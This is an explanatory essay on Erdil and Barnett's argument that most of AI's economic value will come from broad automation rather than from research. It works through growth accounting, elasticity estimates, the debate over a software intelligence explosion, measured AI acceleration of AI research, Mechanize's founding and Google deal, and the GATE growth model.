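# Broad automation or automated research: the case made by Epoch AI and Mechanize writers

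## The writers, their claim and the economic terms it uses

Artificial intelligence could raise economic output by speeding up research, which would bring better drugs, machines and methods sooner. It could also raise output by doing ordinary work that employers already pay people to do, such as bookkeeping or customer service. Most people who write on the subject expect some of each. They disagree about the relative size of the two effects, and the disagreement affects what AI companies choose to build and how much warning the public gets before growth speeds up.

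Epoch AI is an institute that studies the progress of AI and its economic effects. In 2025 it published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, in which its researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation, meaning the use of AI for work tasks across the whole economy. They expect research and development (R&D) to contribute a fairly small part, even after AI outperforms people at every relevant task.

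They have two main reasons. First, they think "explicit" R&D explains less of past growth than people assume. By "explicit" they mean work that someone pays for and counts as research, as distinct from learning on the job, better management or the spread of known methods. Companies also capture only part of the benefit of their own research, so they have less reason to use AI systems for it. Second, they think research is hard to automate. A researcher's job includes handling equipment, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a long project on course, and an AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs as well.

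Erdil and Barnett claim that both the revenue AI companies earn and the total value AI creates will come mostly from outside research. The point about captured benefit is a good reason to expect this of revenue, but not of total value. If anything, it suggests that research is worth more to society than its profits indicate, because the company that pays for research does not capture the benefits that spill over to rivals and customers. The claim about total value has to rest on evidence about growth.

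They call what they expect a "general automation explosion", a name they admit is less catchy than "intelligence explosion". They expect growing computing infrastructure to let AI do more kinds of tasks each year. As companies deploy it, the public would experience several waves of job displacement before growth becomes explosive. They think this process could take several years or even decades. They argue that AI companies would therefore profit more from agents that browse the web and use office software than from "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoning models that assist biologists. Policymakers, they add, should not assume that public opinion on AI will stay as it was in 2025, because automation will have displaced workers on a large scale by the time AI transforms growth.

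### The view they oppose

Erdil and Barnett describe the opposing view as the claim that AI will change the economy mainly through research. They attribute versions of it to three heads of AI companies, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five ways AI could benefit humanity in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Erdil and Barnett classify three of the five as research (in biology, neuroscience and economics), and they write that he never clearly argues that deploying AI throughout the economy would itself bring high growth. Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". He also mentioned "radical abundance" but, by their account, named no way to reach it other than research. Hassabis has since handed over the day-to-day running of the laboratory,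 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI takes a milder position. In "Three Observations" he suggests that AI might in some ways resemble the transistor, a discovery that spread throughout the economy. This is close to Erdil and Barnett's own position, but they report that he too singles out scientific progress as the effect likely to "surpass everything else".

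In this account, only Altman compares research with other uses of AI. Amodei and Hassabis are talking about what would be good for humanity, and a cure for a disease can matter enormously to people while adding little to measured output. Someone could therefore agree with Erdil and Barnett about output and with Hassabis about what is most worth having. Erdil and Barnett intend their claim to cover social as well as economic value, but almost all their figures are for output, productivity and spending.

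The writers accept that a technology able to automate research entirely, and used for nothing else, would be highly valuable. They think it would likely add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, and they call this hard to argue against. But they deny that automating research would be the *most* valuable use of such a technology. To take invented numbers, if an AI added three points to annual growth by doing only research, and eight points by doing ordinary work, then automating research would be highly valuable but still the less valuable use.

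Much of what is said about AI and science supports only the claim that Erdil and Barnett already accept. Even a long list of discoveries made with AI does not settle the dispute unless someone compares it with what the same chips would have produced on other work. Because software is easy to copy, nobody has to choose between a research AI and an office AI. But the two uses compete for computing power, and the dispute is about each one's share of the total.

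### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. Dyos (2025) described Epoch as a nonprofit watchdog of the AI industry in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett helped build GATE, Epoch's model of AI investment, automation and growth. On 17 April 2025, the three announced a company called Mechanize.

In the launch statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they aimed for "the full automation of the economy". They repeated the 2025 essay's prediction that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labor tasks and that "geniuses in a data center" would matter less. They wrote that the AI models of the time could not deliver that value because the models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails". Their proposed solution was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and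 reward. For example, a coding model might attempt the same bug fix many times while an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training then makes the steps that earned high scores more likely. Mechanize would build the simulated work settings in which models could practice.

The founders cited wages to show the size of the market. Workers in the United States earn around 18 trillion dollars a year in total, and workers worldwide earn around 60 trillion. This pitch to investors follows the reasoning of the 2025 essay, in which Erdil and Barnett advised anyone who wants to create the most value to automate whatever the economy pays most for. As an estimate of the market, the wage total needs a heavy discount because it is what employers pay for labor at today's prices. If software did the same work for a tenth of the cost, and several vendors competed to supply it, the vendors would collect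 only a small part of the 60 trillion and their customers would keep the rest. The figure is a better measure of how much work there is to automate than of what a company like Mechanize could earn.

The first backers included Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Gross, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. At an event in San Francisco, Besiroglu called for a fully automated economy and wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which credits the New York Times. He said the company would begin with white-collar work, which needs no robots. Within that, it started with software engineering.

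The launch drew angry replies online, some about the aim itself. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and his venture "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Dyos also noted that policy experts and economists who feared mass unemployment had criticized such startups. Besiroglu told the news site TechCrunch that human wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". Even if wages fell, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

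The first half of that answer fits badly with the company's aim. Complementary roles last only as long as there is work that AI cannot do, and Mechanize's founders want AI to do all of it. The wage argument therefore covers the transition at most. Once AI can do all work, only the second half of the answer applies, and the outcome depends on who owns the capital and what governments choose to pay out.

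Other critics focused on Epoch. One X user took the launch as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to work on frontier AI capabilities. Epoch did not immediately comment when Fortune asked. Besiroglu's remarks to TechCrunch were about wages and income.

The dates give some grounds for the doubt. Barnett had left Epoch before the launch, but Erdil wrote that he and Besiroglu would stay "for another month or so". For a while, then, two founders of a company with a stake in the argument were working at the institute that had published it. The 2025 essay's advice to AI companies also describes Mechanize's market fairly well. None of this shows that the argument is wrong, or that Epoch shaped its earlier research to suit a future business. The founders may well have started the company because they believed what they had written. But their stake in the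 argument is a reason to check their numbers, many of which can be verified because they come from outside sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

A year later, on 24 April 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists the investors as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, while SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) names a group including Friedman, Collison and Patel, who had all backed the company since its launch. The new investors bought less than 2 percent of the company, so the valuation is a weak guide to what the whole company would sell for.

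In early August 2026 Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than 1.5 billion dollars with Mechanize, which had about 35 employees. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) explains that Google would hire some of the staff to help evaluate and develop its models and would take a non-exclusive license to the technology, leaving Mechanize independent. Large technology companies favor this structure because it avoids the antitrust scrutiny that a full takeover attracts, and Google had used it a year earlier with the coding startup Windsurf. The parties might divide the total among license fees, salaries, founders and investors. Google and Mechanize declined to comment, and the sources warned that the terms could change.

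Google completed the deal, Business Insider reported early on 12 September, Chinese time, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), on the Chinese news portal Sina. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Those who moved work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on general data and its final tuning. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize, which expects to continue with other business. The Sina item mentions the loss of the founding team but does not name Erdil or Barnett, so it is unclear what either of them did. It also describes the financial terms as public but gives only the 1.5 billion reported from the August talks, which nobody has confirmed as the price.

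### The economic terms

Erdil and Barnett use terms from growth economics. For example, if a bakery makes more loaves per hour of work than it did last year, its labor productivity has risen. If the owner bought a second oven for the same staff, the gain comes from *capital deepening*, growth in the amount of equipment, buildings and software per worker. If the bakers found a better order for their tasks, with the same staff and ovens, economists count the gain as growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain.

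The simplest textbook version puts both into one equation:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor and $A$ is total factor productivity. Growth in output per worker equals the growth of $A$ plus $\alpha$ times the growth of capital per worker. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, $A$ grows by 1 percent and capital per worker grows by 2 percent, then output per worker grows by 1.8 percent, of which 0.8 percentage points come from capital deepening.

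Nobody observes $A$ directly. Statisticians calculate it by subtraction, so it combines the effects of research with those of better management, learning on the job, the spread of known methods and measurement error. A large part of the dispute is about how much of $A$ to credit to research.

Each exponent in the equation is an *output elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. Erdil and Barnett use a figure of about 0.6 for labor in the United States, which means that 10 percent more labor yields roughly 6 percent more output. AI that does people's work in effect adds to the supply of labor, which is why they regard labor as the obvious target. But economists measure elasticities from fairly small changes, and full automation would be a very large one. If the elasticity stayed at 0.6 throughout, ten times the labor would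 give about four times the output. Whether it would stay there depends on how productive the extra labor can be without extra machines.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures this. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms end up using 0.7 percent more machines per worker. The number 1 is an important threshold. Below it, the scarce input limits output, as in a bakery with a thousand ovens and two bakers. A standard formula shows how tight the limit is. Give two inputs $X$ and $Z$ equal weight:

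$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

An elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.7 makes $\rho$ about −0.43. If both inputs start at 1 and $X$ grows without limit while $Z$ stays fixed, the term in $X$ shrinks towards zero and output levels off at about five times its starting level. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no such ceiling.

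Erdil and Barnett use this reasoning to argue against a software-only singularity, a runaway loop in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If research needs experiments as well as thought, and the two substitute poorly for each other, a shortage of chips for experiments soon stalls the loop. The broad automation they favor faces the same problem, because unlimited AI labor would run short of factories and machines. They answer that an economy that automates work broadly can reinvest its larger output in more capital, which increases the scarce input, while a research program on a fixed stock of chips cannot increase its own.

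## How much research adds to growth, and whether AI research can feed on itself

In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett estimate how much research contributes to growth, using US figures from 1988 to 2022. Labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year. About half of that came from capital deepening, while total factor productivity grew by about 0.8 percent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those 0.8 percentage points to research funded by private firms.

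Erdil and Barnett take their figure for public research from the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, who estimate that such research accounts for about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity, or another 0.2 points. Private and public research together supplied about 0.4 points a year, half of the growth in total factor productivity but only about a fifth of the growth in labor productivity. Erdil and Barnett credit much of the rest to other sources of productivity, such as better management.

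They check the result against spending. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did, and the United States spends about five times as much on capital investment (5 trillion dollars a year) as on private research (1 trillion). The two ratios should roughly agree if companies put their money where it earns the most.

But the agreement is hard to reconcile with their claim that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, since companies should then spend less on it than its contribution to growth would justify. The 0.2 points may leave out much of the spillover, in which case research contributed more than a fifth. Erdil and Barnett respond to this objection that total factor productivity varies between places and periods for so many other reasons that research is unlikely to explain most of its growth.

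The accounting also counts capital deepening separately from research, although new technology is a large part of why companies keep buying equipment. In the textbook model, capital per worker eventually stops growing if total factor productivity does. When total factor productivity grows, investment follows, so with a labor elasticity of 0.6, each point of that growth adds about 1.7 points to growth in output per worker in the long run. Including this investment raises the contribution of research from 0.4 points to about 0.7, or roughly a third of productivity growth.

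Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide up past growth differently. They treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have had essentially no growth up to 2023. The gain comes from handing tasks to machines, which improve much faster than people do. That supports Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on ordinary work, but some of the people who improved the machines were researchers. The numbers are also preliminary, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated.

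### From past shares to a vast increase

Research contributed 0.4 points a year to growth when only people could do it. That past contribution would be a poor guide to the effect if AI multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred, so Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities. They put the output elasticity of research at about a fifth of labor's 0.6, or 0.12. In an influential 2020 paper, Bloom and co-authors assume that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, but point out that even if it were true, the elasticity of research would be only about 0.3.

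They add that the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor in explicit research, which they take as a reason to automate labor in general. But for total value, the same ratio can favor automating research. An elasticity compares equal *percentage* increases, and because research employs so few people, adding the same number of AI workers increases its workforce by a far larger percentage. The table applies the elasticities above to two cases, one in which all the AI workers do ordinary work and one in which they all do research.

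| AI labor added | All in ordinary work | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the current workforce | output up 3% | output up 9% | output up 23% |
| 10 times the current workforce | output 4.2 times as large | output 1.9 times as large | output 4.9 times as large |

In the first row, the AI workers roughly double research labor. Some of the gain would take years, and it might be half as large if the new researchers had to share the existing laboratories, but it would still exceed the 3 percent from ordinary work. By Erdil and Barnett's own figures, then, the first AI workers would create more value in research than in ordinary work, though their employers would capture little of it.

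When AI labor is abundant, whether ordinary work or research adds more to output depends on the elasticity. If all AI workers were put to one use, ordinary work would add much more at 0.12 and slightly less at 0.3. In practice, they would be split between the two. If AI multiplied both kinds of labor by ten, the increase in ordinary labor would raise output about fourfold, and the increase in research labor would raise it by a factor of 1.3 to 2. This comparison favors Erdil and Barnett most, but it extrapolates the elasticities a long way.

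Jones and Tonetti are more pessimistic about both uses. In their simulation of the future, automation spreads through research as well as production, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the resulting acceleration, because the tasks that people still perform limit total output. However, Jones and Tonetti fitted the simulation to the past pace of automation, so it is weak evidence about an AI that learns to do most jobs within a few years.

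Barnett has replied to critics that technological progress takes more than explicit research. New technology also needs infrastructure, tools and people to build and install it, so someone can consider technology essential and still expect research alone to add less to growth than broad automation. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. If AI researchers invented a better battery and AI workers built the factories for it, most of the work would count as broad automation, even though none of it would have happened without the invention.

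He also defines "value" by the effect on economic output. He and Erdil expect AI to speed up medicine too, mainly through work outside research, but their growth figures cannot support that part of the claim.

Another objection is that a government using AI first for chip design, cyber operations and weapons research might gain more power over its rivals than one that automated its whole service sector, even if its economy grew less. Competition between states could then lead them to use AI for research first. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about output, but output would be a poor guide to what governments do with AI.

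### A loop on a fixed stock of chips

AI research could be an exception to all of this arithmetic, because its product is more AI. In a software-only singularity, more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the idea in an equation, given here with $S$ for the efficiency of the software:

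$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\, S^{\phi}\, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the rate at which software improves. $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, $L$ is research labor, and $F$ combines them into research output. The exponent $\phi$ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as software improves, and $\lambda$ accounts for the waste when many researchers work at once. The constant $\theta$ sets the scale. Once AI can do the research, $L$ grows along with $S$.

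If labor can easily replace experiments, the loop runs away when $\phi + \lambda$ exceeds 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho found mixed evidence for this in earlier work on several kinds of software, and the 2025 essay gives a singularity about even odds if researchers are the only input. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is below 1, however, $F$ has a ceiling, and the loop runs away only if $\phi$ alone exceeds 1. Even a human team of constant size could then produce explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so the dispute depends largely on the elasticity.

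Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing. They also point out that, of all fields of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. And programmers have automated parts of their own work for decades, with better code libraries and lately with language models, without setting off an explosion of research. Erdil and Barnett admit that this evidence is of low quality. They call a software-only singularity unlikely but do not rule it out.

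With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of $0.5^{1/\rho} = 0.5^{-2.33} \approx 5$, so on a fixed stock of chips even unlimited researchers would raise the rate of research output at most about fivefold. This limits the rate of progress, whereas Erdil and Barnett describe a limit on the total gain when they say that the loop would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". At five times the usual pace, software that normally becomes three times as efficient each year would become more than 200 times as efficient in one year, unless ideas got harder to find.

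Their statement therefore needs a further assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same research effort improves it only half as fast in percentage terms. A fivefold increase in research output would then bring progress back to its old pace once software was five times as efficient, which is less than an order of magnitude. Software would reach that level in about nine months, instead of the eighteen it would take at the old pace. With a milder assumption, software would improve more before progress slowed to the old pace.

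In April 2025 Tom Davidson answered the essay in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. He had helped write Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In his reply, Davidson rounds $\rho$ to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of six, and writes that he is not sure where the "order of magnitude" comes from.

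Davidson's best argument is that researchers need computing power only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number stays the same. But over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments. Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed over that time.

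He also distrusts the figures from manufacturing. Economists typically estimate them from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while the loop would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The data cover additional workers, but not workers who think faster or better. Over longer periods, companies reorganize production around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers might do the same in days or weeks.

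Davidson thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this range mainly on his sense, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible. The table shows how much faster research would go with fixed computing power and equal weights.

| Research labor | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
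|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times as fast | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines one as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Erdil and Barnett call this kind of feedback loop unlikely, so the two sides may be quite close, and Davidson says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with their overall conclusion.

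Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill have also described a chip technology loop, in which AI researchers design better chips and the better chips run more AI researchers. This loop and the software loop together could keep progress accelerating after software alone had stalled, and this would still be automated research. But the chips also have to be manufactured, and Erdil and Barnett argue that AI could speed that up only if companies deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it.

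Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how far each company shifted from staff to computing power as it became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, high enough that computing power would hardly limit the loop. A second model counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs and gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

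The data are too limited to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The basic estimate is also fragile, since it fell from above the threshold of 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and notes that nobody knows whether larger training runs require more computing power for experiments.

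Later work also casts doubt on the record of software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computing power and software improved together, so estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, research on a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly than the historical record suggests, which favors Erdil and Barnett. However, the same article suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which AI might be able to improve without many more chips.

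### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Erdil and Barnett wrote in 2025 that automation had not dramatically sped up research, and they had little reason at the time to think otherwise. Estimates since then vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed several. A study by the evaluation group METR found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the gain for all labor in AI research at 1.7 times. In an April survey, Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 times. Greenblatt took this to mean that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast, and he doubted the figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees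 4x more productive*.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), of METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

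In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measures overall progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. METR estimates that the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

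Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

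In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an article for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from these figures that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to 1 gives the same number. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. They now all expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

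A speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms depend on both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, labor has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report about twelvefold.

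Even a tenfold gain would not settle the dispute about bottlenecks. In the table above, ten times the labor makes research 2.4 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.7 and 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. METR's range easily covers that difference. The curves differ clearly only at a hundred times the labor or more. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is consistent with either curve.

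Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed during this period either. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which would lower the 1.7 to below about 1.45. He infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, since the company has not published the figures. If he is right, AI has sped up research at Anthropic with the help of many more chips, much as Erdil and Barnett would expect.

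## The GATE model of AI investment, automation and growth

How much investors will spend on chips depends on what they expect AI to earn. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) calculates this spending and the expected earnings together. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and technical progress instead of taking them as assumptions. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *GATE*, and Epoch AI released the paper with a website where anyone can change the parameters. Erdil started the project, and Barnett helped with the writing and the parameter values.

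### Once round the loop

Each year the world economy spends part of its output on AI chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. This spending builds up a stock of *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of every chip already in use, while better chip designs benefit only newly bought chips.

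Buying chips in a hurry is expensive, because chip factories take around two years to build. GATE includes this as an adjustment cost:

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a\, H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,H\,i}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

Here $i$ is the yearly value of new chips at ordinary prices, and $I_Q$ is what the economy pays for them. $Q$ is the existing stock of computing power, and $H$ is the computing power that one dollar buys. By default, $a$ is 2 years and sets how fast the stock can grow before the extra cost becomes large, while $\chi$ is 4 and sets how steeply the cost then rises. If the economy adds chips at a yearly rate of 10 percent of the existing stock, it pays about a third more than the ordinary price. At 100 percent it pays ten times the ordinary price, and at 300 percent a hundred times. For other capital the cost is $I_K = k + a_K k^2/2K$, where $k$ is the new capital at ordinary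 prices, $K$ is the existing stock and $a_K$ is 1 year. Adding 10 percent to that stock in a year costs only 5 percent more than the ordinary price.

Part of the effective compute goes to training AI and the rest to running it. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share $f$ of all work tasks:

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C-\log C_0}{\log C_1-\log C_0}$$

$C$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, multiplied by about 300 because AI can do harder tasks when given more computing time per task. The share starts at $f_0$, which is 10 percent, and stays there until $C$ reaches $C_0$, about $10^{30.5}$ operations. Each tenfold increase in $C$ then adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at $C_1$, about $10^{36.5}$ operations. The estimate of $C_1$ comes from a 2020 report in which Cotra compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. It is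 very uncertain, with a suggested range of $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$.

The compute left for running AI supplies "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Erdil and colleagues assume this requirement rises a billionfold from the easiest task to the hardest. By their figures, one H100, their benchmark chip, could run about 30 million digital workers on the easiest task, while a single worker on the hardest would need about 30 chips.

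People and digital workers then produce the world's output $Y$:

$$Y = A\,E^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}, \qquad E=\left[\int_0^1 E_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$A$ is total factor productivity, $K$ is capital other than AI chips, and $F$ is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.35 and $\mu$ is zero, so $F$ has no effect unless a user changes $\mu$. $E$ is effective labor, which combines all tasks $i$ from the easiest (0) to the hardest (1). $E_i$ is the number of workers on task $i$, including digital workers only if AI can do the task. The default $\rho$ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ of about 0.61, so scarce tasks limit output.

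Finally, an imaginary planner decides how much to consume and how much to invest:

$$\max\int_0^\infty e^{-(\beta-g)t}\,\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad Lc+I_Q+I_H+I_S+I_K\le Y$$

$L$ is the number of people, $c$ is consumption per person and $t$ is time in years. $I_H$ and $I_S$ are spending on chip research and software research. The planner discounts the future at a rate $\beta$ of 5 percent a year, and the population grows at a rate $g$ of 0.25 percent a year. The parameter $\eta$, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Higher output funds more investment, which starts the loop again. By default, the planner knows from the start how much compute each task needs and that AI will eventually do every task.

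### The ceiling set by unautomated tasks

Suppose that AI labor is unlimited on a share $f$ of tasks, and that everyone moves to the remaining ones, so that each of those has $L/(1-f)$ workers. Because $\rho$ is negative, the automated tasks drop out of the formula for effective labor:

$$E=\left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}=L\,(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Without AI, $E$ would equal $L$. AI can therefore multiply effective labor by at most $(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, and output rises by the same factor if capital keeps pace. The table gives this maximum. Its last column assumes instead that no workers can change tasks.

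| Share of tasks automated | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.61 (GATE's default) | $\sigma$ = 0.61, no one changes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 4 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 11 | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 345 | 35 |

If capital stayed fixed, the gain would fall from 345-fold to about 45-fold. Even so, the last few tasks matter a great deal, and going from 70 to 90 percent automated is worth far more than going from 30 to 50 percent.

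The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Erdil and colleagues took their default from the middle of a published range of 0.45 to 0.87. With half of all tasks automated, the low end of that range allows a 3.5-fold gain and the high end about a 200-fold gain. The range also measures how easily firms substitute capital for labor, which is different from how well one task can stand in for another. The paper gives no direct evidence on substitution between tasks.

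The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object to using a single elasticity. In a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell points out that the model applies the same elasticity to every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He thinks most tasks can probably replace one another fairly well, but a minority of close complements will hold the economy back, so he advises users to choose a low elasticity. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, worries that the elasticity will not stay constant. An AI that handles routine work makes an experienced colleague more valuable, but a better AI might supervise or replace that colleague. He thinks this could make many of the model's qualitative predictions fragile. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks, which GATE leaves out. If people keep finding new work that AI cannot yet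 do, $f$ rises more slowly and the ceiling stays lower.

### The default path and the actual economy

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 under GATE's default settings. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, the paper's threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

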